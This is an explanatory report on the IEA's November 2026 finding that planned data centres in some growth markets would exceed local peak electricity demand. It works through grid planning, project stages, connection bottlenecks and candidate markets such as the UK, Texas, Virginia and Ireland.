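# Planned Data Centres and Peak Electricity Demand: The IEA's November 2026 Finding

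## Peak demand, planned capacity and grid connections

In the World Energy Outlook 2026, published on 19 November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that planned data centres in some of the most important growth markets would need more power than current peak demand on the local grid. This assumes that developers build every project, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an account of the Outlook by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

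A data centre is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. A growth market is a country or region where developers plan much new data centre capacity. Peak demand is the highest power that all users of a grid draw at the same moment, usually over a year, and planned capacity is the total power that developers seek for data centres not yet operating. The planned-to-peak ratio is planned capacity divided by peak demand, and the IEA's finding concerns markets where it is above 1. In *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, put the needs of about 140 proposed UK schemes at 50 gigawatts (GW), which is 5 GW above the country's current peak and gives a ratio of about 1.1.

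Developers are planning on this scale because demand for computing is growing fast. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while total global use grew by 3%. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects that year, and the IEA expected their spending to rise by 75% in 2026.

### The IEA and its Outlook

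Oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 oil shock, to coordinate their emergency stocks. It now advises on energy more generally and publishes energy statistics. The country lists accompanying the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) show 32 members, 6 countries in the process of joining and 14 more loosely associated countries, including China and India. The agency has data from governments and companies, and many grid operators read its work, but it does not run grids or approve connections.

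The World Energy Outlook is the IEA's main annual publication. Evans (2026) describes its three main scenarios in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought in. The third scenario starts with a climate target, a return to 1.5°C of warming by 2100, and works backwards to the energy system that would meet it.

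The comparison of planned data centres with peak demand adds up what developers have proposed, whereas a scenario estimates what people will use under a given set of policies, so the two can differ widely. In its June 2026 slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA kept its central outlook for data centre demand to 2030 close to its 2025 outlook despite the surge in investment, because it expected bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains to hold back construction.

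### Power and energy

News coverage of data centres mixes units of power and energy. Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, measured in gigawatts for large amounts. Energy is the amount of electricity the site uses over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). Multiplying power by time gives energy, so 1,000 gigawatts drawn for one hour is one terawatt-hour.

Take a data centre with a 1 GW connection that draws on average 80% of that power all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

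1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 TWh.

Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts electricity use by the world's data centres at roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average draw of about 114 GW. If those data centres also ran at 80% of the power they had requested, their grid connections would total about 143 GW.

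Neither calculation is enough to work out demand at the peak, because that also depends on when the site draws its power, which the annual total doesn't show.

### Why grid planners build for the peak

Power stations have to produce electricity almost exactly when people use it. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs can shift some of it by a few hours, but on most grids they hold only a small part of a day's use. If demand exceeds supply even briefly, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and the operator must cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Wires and transformers also overheat if they carry too much current. Planners therefore size the system for the hour of highest demand they expect, and much of it sits idle for the rest of the year.

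Suppose a grid has a peak demand of 10 GW and an average demand of 6 GW. Its users take about 53 TWh a year. Power stations with a combined capacity of 6 GW could in principle produce that much energy by running at full output all year, but they would fall 4 GW short at peak demand.

Planners want more than 10 GW in this case, because power stations break down and weather forecasts go wrong. The reserve margin measures the extra:

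reserve margin = (dependable capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand.

Dependable capacity is the capacity planners think they can count on at the peak. A solar farm adds almost nothing to it when the peak falls on a winter evening, however much the farm produces in June. With 11.5 GW of dependable capacity, the example grid has a reserve margin of 15%. The right margin depends on the mix of plants and on how often a country will accept shortages. Many North American planners aim for no more than one shortage in ten years.

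If the 1 GW data centre connects to this grid and draws 0.8 GW at the peak hour, peak demand rises to 10.8 GW and the reserve margin falls to about 6.5%. Restoring the margin to 15% takes 0.92 GW of new dependable capacity, which is more than the data centre draws because the reserve has to grow with the peak. Planners also may not be able to assume that the site will draw only 0.8 GW. A firm connection entitles the user to its full power at all times, barring faults, so a cautious planner will allow for the full 1 GW unless experience shows that such sites draw less.

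Most other loads add far less to the peak than their size suggests. The kettles and ovens in a street of houses would overload the local cable if everyone switched them on together, but people don't, and the grid company relies on that. Timing can matter even more than size. If electric cars used the same 7 TWh a year as the data centre, but only between midnight and eight in the morning, they would draw about 2.4 GW during those hours. On a grid with low demand at night and an early-evening peak, they would add nothing to the peak.

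A data centre that runs day and night adds almost its full load to peak demand, because its servers are on whether the peak falls on a January evening or an August afternoon. In hot weather the site may well draw more than usual, because its cooling plant works harder at the same time as everyone else's air conditioners.

However, a steady load also uses electricity at three in the morning, when power stations would otherwise stand idle, which spreads the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. In the example above, the data centre accounts for about 7% of the new peak but nearly 12% of the energy. If it could use less power during the few hours of the year when the grid is most strained, the grid would keep most of the extra sales and avoid much of the extra building.

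Data centres are not the main driver of peak demand worldwide. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, an account of the previous year's Outlook, reported that the IEA expected peak electricity demand to rise 40%, mainly because of cooling. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* noted that air conditioning in India and Southeast Asia will push up both annual consumption and peak loads. But air conditioners are added one household at a time across whole countries, while data centres arrive in blocks of hundreds of megawatts and cluster in a few places, so the strain appears in a single market's figures long before it is visible in global ones.

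A grid can run out of spare capacity well below a planned-to-peak ratio of 1. The example grid has 1.5 GW to spare at its peak, and data centres drawing that much would use up the entire reserve at a ratio of only 0.15. At a ratio of 1, with every project built and drawing its full power, peak demand would double.

### What "planned" can mean

All this assumes that the data centre exists. A large project goes through roughly eight stages before it draws the power its developer asked for:

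1. Announcement. A company names a place and a size. It may not yet have asked any grid company for anything.
2. Land. The developer buys a site, or pays for an option to buy one later, and seeks planning permission.
3. Connection application. The developer asks the grid company for a stated amount of power by a stated date. The project joins the connection queue, the list of projects whose developers have asked for a grid connection and do not yet have one.
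4. Study. The grid company's engineers model the network with the new load on it. They work out which lines and transformers they would have to add or strengthen, at what cost and by when.
5. Contract. Both sides sign an agreement that fixes the power, the date and who pays for the works. The developer often has to put down a substantial sum.
6. Construction. Builders put up the data centre while the grid company builds the connection. The two jobs run on separate schedules, and either can finish first.
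7. Energising. The grid company switches the connection on.
8. Ramp-up. The operator fills the halls with servers, over months or years, and the draw climbs towards the power in the contract. It may never get there.

The order is not fixed. Some developers apply for a connection before they have land, and some announce nothing until they hold a contract. In the IEA's comparison, a project at any of the first six stages can count as "planned". Announcing a project costs a company very little, whereas the owner of a project under construction has already spent substantial money and has a strong reason to finish.

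Whether planned data centre capacity exceeds a market's peak demand can depend on which stage of development is counted. Suppose that in a market with a 10 GW peak, developers have announced 15 GW of data centres. They have applied for connections for 12 GW of this, signed contracts for 5 GW and started building 2 GW. The planned-to-peak ratio is then 1.5, 1.2, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the stage, and only the announced and applied-for totals put it above 1. A ratio given without its stage is therefore hard to interpret, and markets can't be ranked if their ratios use different stages.

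A single project can be at several stages at once. The developer of a 1 GW campus may have a contract for the first 200 MW, an application in for the next 300 MW and only a drawing for the rest. Counting the full 1 GW as under construction would overstate the capacity at that stage fivefold.

The IEA used satellite images to track construction of data centres whose developers plan to generate power on site from natural gas, and found that many of these projects were still at an early stage. Knowing each project's stage helps in estimating the realisation rate, the share of planned capacity that developers will finally build and connect, but is not enough to determine it.

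### Generation, transmission and the substation

A data centre needs three things from the grid, and any one of them can be missing while the others are plentiful. So when a grid company tells a developer to wait, the reason may be a shortage of electricity, as people often assume, but it may also be something else.

The reserve margin is the generating capacity left over when demand peaks. It applies to the whole system, or at least a large zone of it. If the margin is too small, the system needs more generating capacity or less demand at the peak.

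High-voltage transmission lines carry power over long distances from power stations to the regions that use it. A country may have a surplus in its windy north and a shortage around its capital because the lines between them are full. Operators keep the flow on each line below its physical limit so that the remaining lines can take over if one fails. When a line is full, adding a power station at the surplus end does not help supply a data centre at the other end.

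Transformers at the local substation lower the voltage to a level the site can use, and each is rated for a maximum load. If a substation has 100 megawatts to spare and a developer wants 300, the developer must wait for new equipment, even if half the country's power stations are idle on a mild night.

The IEA's June slides list gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines separately on a timeline of bottlenecks. This seems right, because easing one bottleneck does not ease the others. Slow grid connections have led some developers to install gas turbines on their own sites. They avoid the full lines and substations, but then have to join the manufacturers' waiting list for turbines.

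Electrek, a trade news site, took the IEA's *Electricity 2026* report to mean that the grid has replaced generation as the main bottleneck. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are stuck in connection queues, including wind and solar farms and batteries as well as large users such as data centres. Some of these projects would supply electricity but cannot reach the grid, so a shortage of connections can lead to a shortage of generation.

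The planned-to-peak ratio compares planned data centre capacity with peak demand across a whole market, so it is mostly relevant to generation. A ratio above 1 does not show whether the lines or the substations would reach their limits first. Even in a market with a ratio of 0.1, the next data centre in a particular district may be unable to connect for years if most of the planned capacity there depends on the same two or three substations.

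## What the IEA reported in November 2026

Journalists gave little space to the IEA's comparison of planned data centres with peak demand. 金融界, which published the fullest account, covered the comparison in one sentence and did not name any markets or give any ratios.

The finding compares developers' current plans with the grid's current peak demand, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what they eventually build. It also leaves out growth in other users' demand. Suppose developers plan 11 GW in a market with a 10 GW peak, a ratio of 1.1. If other users' peak demand grows by 3% a year, it reaches about 11.6 GW after five years, and the ratio falls to about 0.95. The lower ratio doesn't leave the grid better off, because it then has to serve the other users' growth as well as the data centres.

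### What the press accounts leave open

金融界 did not say which stages of development the IEA counted as planned. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, wrote of data centres "already announced", which would be the broadest definition. But O'Sullivan's article appears to be a rough translation of one in the Italian magazine Panorama, so its wording is weak evidence for the IEA's definition.

"Local" is just as vague. It could refer to a country, a US state, the area of one grid operator or the territory of a single utility. Suppose developers plan 6 GW of data centres around a city where the utility's peak demand is 4 GW and the country's is 40 GW. The same plans give a ratio of 1.5 for the utility and 0.15 for the country.

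Journalists also did not report whether the IEA used last year's peak or the highest on record. This probably matters least, because peaks usually change by only a few per cent a year, which could alter the result only where the ratio is close to 1. It matters more whether the IEA counted the full power that developers asked for or the lower amount it expects them to draw. The planned total may also include sites that run entirely on their own gas turbines, which add nothing to the grid's peak. According to O'Sullivan, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google have all signed deals for gas turbines, often on the data centre's site.

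The coverage does not identify the dataset or chart behind the comparison. The IEA's satellite survey of large AI sites, which supplied the most widely reported number, probably could not support the comparison by itself, because it covers only 93 sites and the IET counted about 140 proposed schemes in the UK alone.

### Fewer than 100 projects and the UK's peak

金融界 reported that fewer than 100 large projects dedicated to AI would together need 50 GW, roughly the UK's peak demand. Separately, it gave the number of large AI sites that the IEA follows by satellite as 93. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, put the two figures together and gave 93 large "AI factories" a projected capacity of around 50 GW. O'Sullivan did the same. So the projects in the UK comparison are almost certainly the 93 sites, and their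 average size is:

50 GW ÷ 93 ≈ 0.54 GW, or about 540 MW.

If each of the 93 sites drew 80% of its capacity all year, together they would use about 350 TWh. That is more than a third of what the IEA projects all the world's data centres will use in 2030, but developers would have to finish and fill every site by then for the sites to use that much.

The comparison with the UK only gives a sense of scale. The press accounts do not give the sites' locations, and the comparison is not evidence that planned capacity exceeds peak demand in the UK or anywhere else. It is easy to confuse with the IET's figure, because the UK schemes also total 50 GW. Those schemes average about 360 MW and would all be in one country, so it makes sense to divide their total by that country's peak. The IET puts the UK's peak at 45 GW, so 50 GW is a fairly loose match even for "roughly". Some journalists wrote of Great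 Britain instead of the UK. The difference is Northern Ireland, which shares a power system with the Republic of Ireland and is too small to affect the rounded figures.

It is less clear how far along the 93 sites are. O'Sullivan described all of them as under construction, while 金融界 reported only that the IEA monitors their progress. 金融界 added that, according to the satellite images, data centre capacity had grown tenfold in two years. This must refer to the large AI sites, because the electricity use of all data centres could hardly have risen by only 17% in 2025 if the world's total capacity were growing that fast. Capacity can also grow tenfold from a very small base, so the figure does not show how much of the 50 GW is already running.

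### The projection for 2030

The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, described this as double the current level, which implies about 500 TWh today. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year, slightly slower than the 17% growth in 2025. According to O'Sullivan, data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

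A scenario's results also depend on its assumptions. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), part of the previous year's Outlook, presented several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". Evans pointed out that the Current Policies Scenario in effect assumes that governments everywhere abandon the new policies they have planned. The choice of scenario may matter less for data centres than for coal plants or cars, because data centre growth depends heavily on what a few large companies decide to spend. The press accounts give a 2030 figure only for the Stated Policies Scenario, so they do not show how far the figures in the other scenarios differ.

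The projection differs from the planned total mainly in that its parts must be consistent with each other. It cannot include more data centres than chip factories can equip, or more than power stations and grids can supply with electricity. The planned total adds up proposals that developers make separately, so it can exceed what the world could build.

O'Sullivan reported that the IEA expects 120 GW of new data centre capacity worldwide by the end of the decade. The schemes proposed in the UK would make up more than 40% of that, though the UK is far from the largest market. Unless the rest of the world builds surprisingly little, developers will finish many of the UK schemes late or never.

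The projection also covers the whole world in 2030, whereas the planned total covers one market and may include projects due well after 2030 or with no completion date. So the projection does not contradict the finding. A market could have a planned-to-peak ratio of 2 today, and the world's data centres could still use 1,000 TWh in 2030 if developers drop or delay enough projects.

The projection is the better guide to how much electricity data centres will use. The planned total is more useful for judging how many requests a grid company may have to handle, and how much it would have to build to meet them all in full.

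### What the IEA had said before

The IEA's earlier figures were mostly about energy. Its April 2025 special report, *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. Articles still cited both figures more than a year later. Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026) gave the 2024 figure, about 1.5% of the world's supply. James (2026), in *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030*, gave the 2030 figure and compared it with Japan's entire electricity use.

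The new projection is therefore only about 6% higher than the one from April 2025. Journalists could describe both projections as a doubling because electricity use had risen in the meantime. The earlier projection was about 2.3 times use in 2024. Adding 2025's growth of 17% to the 2024 figure gives about 486 TWh, and the new projection of 1,000 TWh is roughly twice that. The small revision is also consistent with Evans's finding that the Outlook's main scenarios changed little in a year, despite the energy shock from the Hormuz crisis.

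In the World Energy Outlook 2025, published in November 2025, the IEA attributed less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand to data centres and AI. According to the IIR's account, the share was larger in the United States, where developers were putting many of the new sites. The IEA had therefore already drawn attention to the difference between a modest global effect and large local ones a year before it compared planned data centres with local peak demand.

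The IEA published its next special report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, in April 2026, when AI servers were using far more power in the same space. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their power density increased 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and is due to increase another fourfold by 2027, a 44-fold rise in seven years. Within a few years, equipment the size of a household refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 homes. The IEA also warned that demand from AI data centres swings quickly and widely, and that on-site gas plants can struggle to follow it. These findings cover the power needs of individual sites and don't show how all the planned sites in a market compare with its peak demand.

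The satellite work probably began before the 2026 Outlook as well. The IEA's April report had already credited two people for geospatial analysis, the study of maps and images of places, although 金融界 presented the satellite work as a new step.

The comparison of a market's planned data centres with that market's own peak electricity demand seems to be new in November 2026. It is more useful to a grid planner than data centres' share of world electricity use, even though the markets' boundaries are unclear from the press accounts.

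### How journalists reported the finding

金融界 kept the condition that developers complete every project. O'Sullivan hinted at a condition but never stated it, writing that the power of announced data centres "would exceed" the local peak in several major markets. O'Sullivan also left out the qualifier "growth", so a reader could take the finding to cover large markets in general.

The Italian headline strayed further from the IEA's finding. Zazoom Social News' *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* (2026), a summary of the Panorama article, has a title that means "AI data centres are ready but remain in the dark". The IEA compared the peak with planned projects rather than finished data centres, although some finished ones may well be waiting for power.

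Other articles led with different numbers. Kitson focused on carbon dioxide emissions, which the IEA expects to rise by 70% by 2030, and did not mention the comparison with peak demand. Morales's headline conflated the doubling of data centre demand with the 50 GW of the 93 sites, implying that the doubling would add a load equal to Great Britain's. An alternative headline for Udinmwen's (2026) TechRadar article, *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, conflated the same two figures.

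The comparison with Great Britain applies to the capacity of the 93 sites, while the doubling refers to the yearly electricity use of all the world's data centres. Doubling that use adds about 500 TWh a year. Great Britain draws 45 GW only at its peak, and would use only 394 TWh a year even if it drew that much in every hour. The projected growth is therefore well above Great Britain's yearly electricity use, and the headlines understated it.

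## Markets where planned data centres exceed peak demand

*国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a story from the Chinese news site 界面新闻 republished by 东方财富网, does not name the markets in the IEA's comparison, and neither does 金融界. The page is tagged "Ireland", "Dublin" and "Google", but its text mentions none of them, so the tags are poor evidence that the IEA named Ireland. The article also omits the word "local", which appears in 金融界. A journalist may have added that word, in which case it is not evidence of where the IEA drew the markets' boundaries.

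The table therefore lists candidate markets, not the IEA's own list. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs the grid that serves most of the state. Dominion is Virginia's largest electric utility, and most of Northern Virginia's data centres are in its territory. The peak demand figures outside the UK, and the planned data centre totals for Texas and Virginia, are widely quoted round numbers rather than figures from current filings. They are precise enough to show that the ratio of planned capacity to peak demand is near 2 or near 0.1, but not to show whether a ratio close to 1 is above or below it.

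| Market | Planned capacity | What the figure counts | Peak demand | Planned-to-peak ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (Dominion) | 47 GW, September 2025 | Every stage of agreement, from substation design onwards | 24 GW, 2025 | About 2 |
| Virginia (Dominion) | About 10 GW, September 2025 | Signed supply agreements only | 24 GW, 2025 | About 0.4 |
| Texas (ERCOT) | At least 140 GW, late 2025 | Connection requests | 85.5 GW, August 2023 | At least 1.6 |
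| UK | 50 GW, 2026 | Proposed schemes | 45 GW, current in 2026 | 1.1 |
| Ireland | 5.8 GW by 2040, June 2026 | Growth that government policy would allow, not a list of projects | 6 GW, January 2025 | Just under 1 |
| Peninsular Malaysia | About 6 GW, 2026 | The planned total for all of Southeast Asia | 20 GW, 2024 | 0.3 if all of it were in Malaysia |
| United States | At least 187 GW, late 2025 | The Texas requests and Dominion's 47 GW only | 760 GW, July 2025 | At least 0.25 |
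| China | 120 GW by 2030 | New capacity the IEA expects worldwide | 1,500 GW, July 2025 | 0.08 if all of it were in China |

### The UK

The UK is the only market in the table for which a single source gives both planned capacity and peak demand. The IET describes the 140 schemes as "proposed", which could mean any stage before construction.

The ratio of 1.1 is also fragile. If developers dropped 14 schemes of average size, the total would equal the peak. If every scheme went ahead but drew only 80% of the power requested, the sites would need 40 GW, which is below the peak.

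The choice of peak matters more in the UK than in most markets. Where demand has grown steadily, the latest peak is close to the record. Great Britain's demand peaked at around 60 GW in the 2000s and then fell, as heavy industry shrank and lighting and appliances became more efficient. Small generators on local networks also now meet some of the demand that the national operator used to record. The ratio of the same 50 GW of schemes to the 60 GW peak is about 0.8.

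The current peak is still the better choice for judging strain on the grid. Many of the coal plants that helped meet the old record have closed, so the system may no longer be able to carry 60 GW, as it once did.

### Texas

In late 2025, ERCOT's queue of large users seeking a connection passed 200 GW. Data centres made up more than 70% of the queue, or at least 140 GW, compared with demand on the grid that reached 85.5 GW in August 2023.

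Planned data centres exceed peak demand by a much wider margin in Texas than in the UK. Developers could withdraw a third of the 140 GW requested in Texas and the remainder would still exceed the state's 2023 peak. But requests come early in a project, and some are duplicates or speculative. The Texas requests alone exceed the 120 GW of new capacity that the IEA expects worldwide by 2030, so developers are unlikely to build all the requested data centres by then.

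ERCOT is a good boundary for this comparison because its grid has only small links to its neighbours. Texas cannot import much power when it runs short, so nearly all the generation for its data centres would have to be in Texas too.

### Virginia, counted two ways

Dominion said it had about 47 GW of data centre capacity at various stages of contracting in September 2025. Its customers sign three agreements in turn. The first authorises Dominion to design a substation at the customer's expense. The second authorises it to start building and makes the customer liable for the cost. The third, the supply agreement, commits the customer to buying power.

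Dominion counts all three as contracting, but a customer who has paid only for a design is closer to the study stage than to a contract for power. Peak demand in the Dominion zone is about 24 GW, so the ratio depends heavily on which agreements count:

All three agreements: 47 GW ÷ 24 GW ≈ 2.0.

Supply agreements only: 10 GW ÷ 24 GW ≈ 0.4.

The higher ratio indicates how much Dominion might have to build if every customer went ahead. The lower ratio, 0.4, covers customers who would find it expensive to leave, and is still very high for a single industry. If those customers all drew their full power at the peak, they would raise peak demand by about 40%, far more than an ordinary reserve margin could absorb.

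The ratio depends as much on the area measured as on the stage of the projects counted. Dominion belongs to PJM, a grid operator that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and had a peak of about 160 GW in summer 2025. Dividing Dominion's 47 GW by PJM's peak gives about 0.3. PJM's actual ratio must be higher, because developers also plan data centres in the territories of its other utilities.

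The PJM boundary makes sense for generation, since a power station in Pennsylvania can help supply Virginia. The Dominion boundary is more informative for transmission, because the lines into Virginia have limited capacity.

### Ireland

Three quantities are easy to confuse in Ireland: the electricity data centres use now, the amount grid companies have contracted to supply, and the amount government policy would allow.

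Irish data centres used about 7 TWh in 2024, or 22% of the country's metered electricity. That is an average of about 0.8 GW, and because their load is steady, they probably drew a similar amount at the peak. This demand is already part of the 6 GW peak, so it does not count as planned capacity.

Contracted capacity is larger. In 2021 the grid operator EirGrid had contracts for roughly 1.8 GW with data centres and other large users, about 30% of the 2025 peak. Some of the difference between 1.8 GW and 0.8 GW belongs to sites that developers had not finished, and some is power that running sites have a right to but do not use, so not all of it is planned capacity.

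The largest figure comes from The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed entire power usage of Irish Republic* (2026), which reports that a government-backed policy would make room for additional data centres using up to 5.8 GW by 2040. That is about 97% of the 6 GW peak. However, 5.8 GW is the upper limit on growth under the policy, and developers may not have proposed that much, so the figure does not show whether Ireland is one of the IEA's markets.

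The headline can still be right even though the ratio is below 1, if it refers to a year's electricity use. If the additional data centres drew 5.8 GW all year, they would use:

5.8 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 51 TWh.

Ireland used about 32 TWh of electricity in 2024, including data centres. If the additional sites drew more than about 63% of 5.8 GW on average, they would use more electricity in a year than the whole country did in 2024.

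Ireland's existing data centres draw 0.8 GW, and the additional sites would draw 5.8 GW at full power. The total of 6.6 GW exceeds the country's current peak of 6 GW, though the additional sites alone fall slightly below it. If they all drew full power at the peak and nothing else changed, Ireland's peak would rise to 11.8 GW.

The policy also runs to 2040, so other demand has time to grow. If the peak without new data centres rose by 2% a year from 2026, it would reach about 7.9 GW by 2040, and 5.8 GW would be about 70% of that.

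### Malaysia, China and the United States

Malaysia is a growth market, but its planned data centre capacity is probably well below its peak electricity demand. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the IEA's 2026 work on AI, puts planned capacity in Southeast Asia at over 6 GW and singles out Malaysia. Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live, has a peak demand of about 20 GW. Even if all the region's planned capacity were there, it would equal only about 30% of that peak.

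The article does not specify which project stages the regional figure of 6 GW covers, and a count of every announcement would probably be higher. But Malaysia alone would need more than three times that figure for its planned data centres to match its peak demand. The ratio of planned capacity to peak demand could be much higher in Johor, the state next to Singapore where developers have concentrated their projects.

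China is the clearest case of a large market where planned data centre capacity is below peak demand. Its demand reached about 1,500 GW in July 2025. To exceed that, developers would need to propose more than twelve times the new data centre capacity that the IEA expects worldwide by 2030. Some Chinese provinces or cities may well have far higher ratios of planned capacity to peak demand, but a national figure doesn't show them.

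It is harder to tell whether the United States belongs in this group. Its peak was about 760 GW in July 2025, and the Texas requests and Dominion's 47 GW alone come to about a quarter of that. Adding requests to every other American utility would raise the ratio, possibly by a lot, since developers often approach several utilities about one project. Counting only what developers are likely to build by 2030 would make it far lower. The 120 GW of new capacity that the IEA expects worldwide is only about 16% of the American peak.

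## Why data centres cluster and what this does to local grids

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but in 2025 they used as much as 20–30% in the states, cities and regions where they cluster, according to the IEA's April 2026 report. Developers have several reasons to build near other data centres, and only some of those reasons are weaker for AI sites.

### What draws data centres to the same places

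Long-distance fibre-optic cables meet at exchange points, buildings where networks exchange traffic. A data centre beside an exchange point can reach many networks over a few kilometres of cable, while one far away needs a long route, and preferably a second in case a digger cuts the first.

Building close together also keeps delays short. Light covers about 200 km of fibre in a millisecond, so every 100 km between a user and a server adds about a millisecond to the round trip. That is too short to notice on a web page, but it matters to share traders and to cloud companies, which often copy a customer's data to a second building before confirming that it is safe. Amazon keeps the data centres in each of its cloud regions within about 100 km of each other. According to IO+'s *the energy industry needs to understand more about compute*, an account of a talk by the IEA's Thomas Spencer, delay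 was historically the reason for the tight clusters near major cities on the agency's map of 11,000 data centres.

Developers also want cheap electricity, but they need a grid connection to use it. Sustainability Online's *Almost all data centres in the US* describes research at New York University in which electricity capacity had the strongest influence on where American data centres were built. Former power stations, increasingly coal plants, are popular sites because they already have transmission lines. Latitude Media, an energy news site, reported that cool climates also attract data centres because they reduce the cost of cooling.

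A large campus also needs a big plot and permission to build on it. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA (2025) credited Northern Virginia's growth partly to faster local government approvals, coordinated with utilities' planning.

Tax can determine which of two otherwise similar places an operator chooses. Servers make up much of the cost of a data centre and operators replace them every few years, so a sales tax exemption saves them money each time. In 2009 Virginia lost a $1 billion project to neighbouring North Carolina. It then widened its tax exemption for data centre equipment, and has since extended it to 2035.

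Once a cluster exists, it attracts more data centres, because electricians, builders and technicians who know the work already live nearby and the local utility has connected such customers before. This helps explain why a cluster can keep growing after its original advantage has faded.

### Whether AI sites are moving away

Delay to users hardly matters for AI training, in which a company runs data through a model for weeks or months and no customer is waiting. The IEA says the same of some kinds of inference, the use of a finished model. If a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer, the extra 10 milliseconds that 1,000 km of distance adds makes little difference.

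Delay between chips still matters, so companies usually put all the chips for a training run on one campus, which makes each site bigger. This constraint is loosening, and Microsoft announced in 2025 that it had linked campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia to train models together. Power, land and quick permits matter more for training than for older kinds of computing, because few places can quickly supply a developer with a gigawatt.

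The IEA examined 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, each designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW, and found 19 of them within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people. Workers, roads and existing transmission lines are plausible reasons for building near cities. Network delay is an unlikely one, since moving another few hundred kilometres away would add only a few milliseconds.

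The test is also easy to pass, because the United States has more than 300 cities of that size. Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI's partners built the first Stargate campus, has about 125,000 people and is roughly 240 km from Fort Worth. A developer can therefore build outside the established hubs and still be "near a city" by this measure.

A data centre may strain the grid more in a small city than in a large one. The IEA estimated that the smallest of the 21 sites would use as much electricity as 600,000 households. A city of 100,000 people has about 40,000 households, so the site would use about 15 times as much electricity as all the city's homes.

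Developers who leave the old hubs mostly seem to form new ones. In Virginia and Ohio, nearly all planned capacity would expand existing clusters. In Texas, most planned capacity would form new clusters, some near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin and others farther out, close to energy supplies.

### How the IEA measures concentration

For its 2026 report, the IEA grouped data centres with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. Roughly, the algorithm adds up the designed capacity within 100 km of each site. If the total reaches 500 MW, the sites form a cluster, and overlapping clusters merge. Any remaining site counts as unclustered.

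By this measure, about 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in clusters today. The share will pass 65% when developers finish the sites under construction, and would pass 70% if they also built everything announced. Existing clusters account for about 65% of the capacity under construction but only about 55% of the capacity announced. This suggests a gradual spread to new places, although announced projects are more likely to fall through than those under construction.

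According to the IEA's 2025 report, just over 15% of capacity under development was in the world's ten largest markets. The share a year later is much higher, mostly because the definition is broader and now includes every group of sites above 500 MW.

The 500 MW threshold becomes a less reliable measure of clustering as sites get larger. The large AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite average about 540 MW, so a typical one could reach the threshold on its own. Some of the projected rise in clustering may therefore come from larger sites rather than from developers choosing the same places. The difference hardly matters for the local grid, which has to supply 500 MW in one area either way.

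The IEA has also compared data centres with other industries. In slides on the United States, the IEA (2024) ranked eight kinds of facility by spatial concentration, including warehouses, factories, power plants, steel plants and mines, and called the concentration of data centres "exceptionally high". Singh (2026), in *The Energy and AI Nexus*, also compared distance from urban areas, on a scale of 0 to 200 km, for data centres, factories, steel plants, coal mines and mineral mines. The charts don't print each industry's value, so they are better evidence of the ranking than of how far apart the industries are.

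The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* pointed out that a large data centre can draw as much power as a steel mill with an electric arc furnace. Steel mills are less likely to share an area, however, because a mill gains little from having another next door. Mines have to be where the ore is, even if that is far from a city. Grid companies have long experience of connecting one very large customer in one place, but much less of connecting twenty.

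### How a district runs out of power

The first few data centres in a district often connect cheaply because they use existing capacity. Suppose a substation has three transformers that can each carry 100 MW. The grid company has to keep everyone supplied if one fails, so it can promise only 200 MW. That is enough for two 80 MW data centres, but the developer of a third has to wait for another transformer or a new substation.

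All of a substation's capacity can be reserved long before it is all in use. Once a grid company accepts a connection request, it reserves that capacity for the customer and can't sell it to anyone else, even if the customer never uses it.

New substations only help if the lines that feed them have room. Take a country with 50 GW of dependable capacity and a peak demand of 40 GW, a comfortable reserve margin of 25%. Four lines, each able to carry 1 GW, run into the district around its capital, and power stations inside the district can produce 0.5 GW. The operator must allow for the loss of one line, so the most it can safely supply is:

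3 × 1 GW + 0.5 GW = 3.5 GW.

If the district's peak demand is already 3.4 GW, a developer who asks for 300 MW will be refused, although the country has 10 GW to spare. A fifth line would raise the limit to 4.5 GW, and a 300 MW power station inside the district would raise it to 3.8 GW.

Real limits are often tighter than this because power flows along every available path, splitting unevenly according to each path's electrical properties. The first line to reach its capacity sets the limit for the rest.

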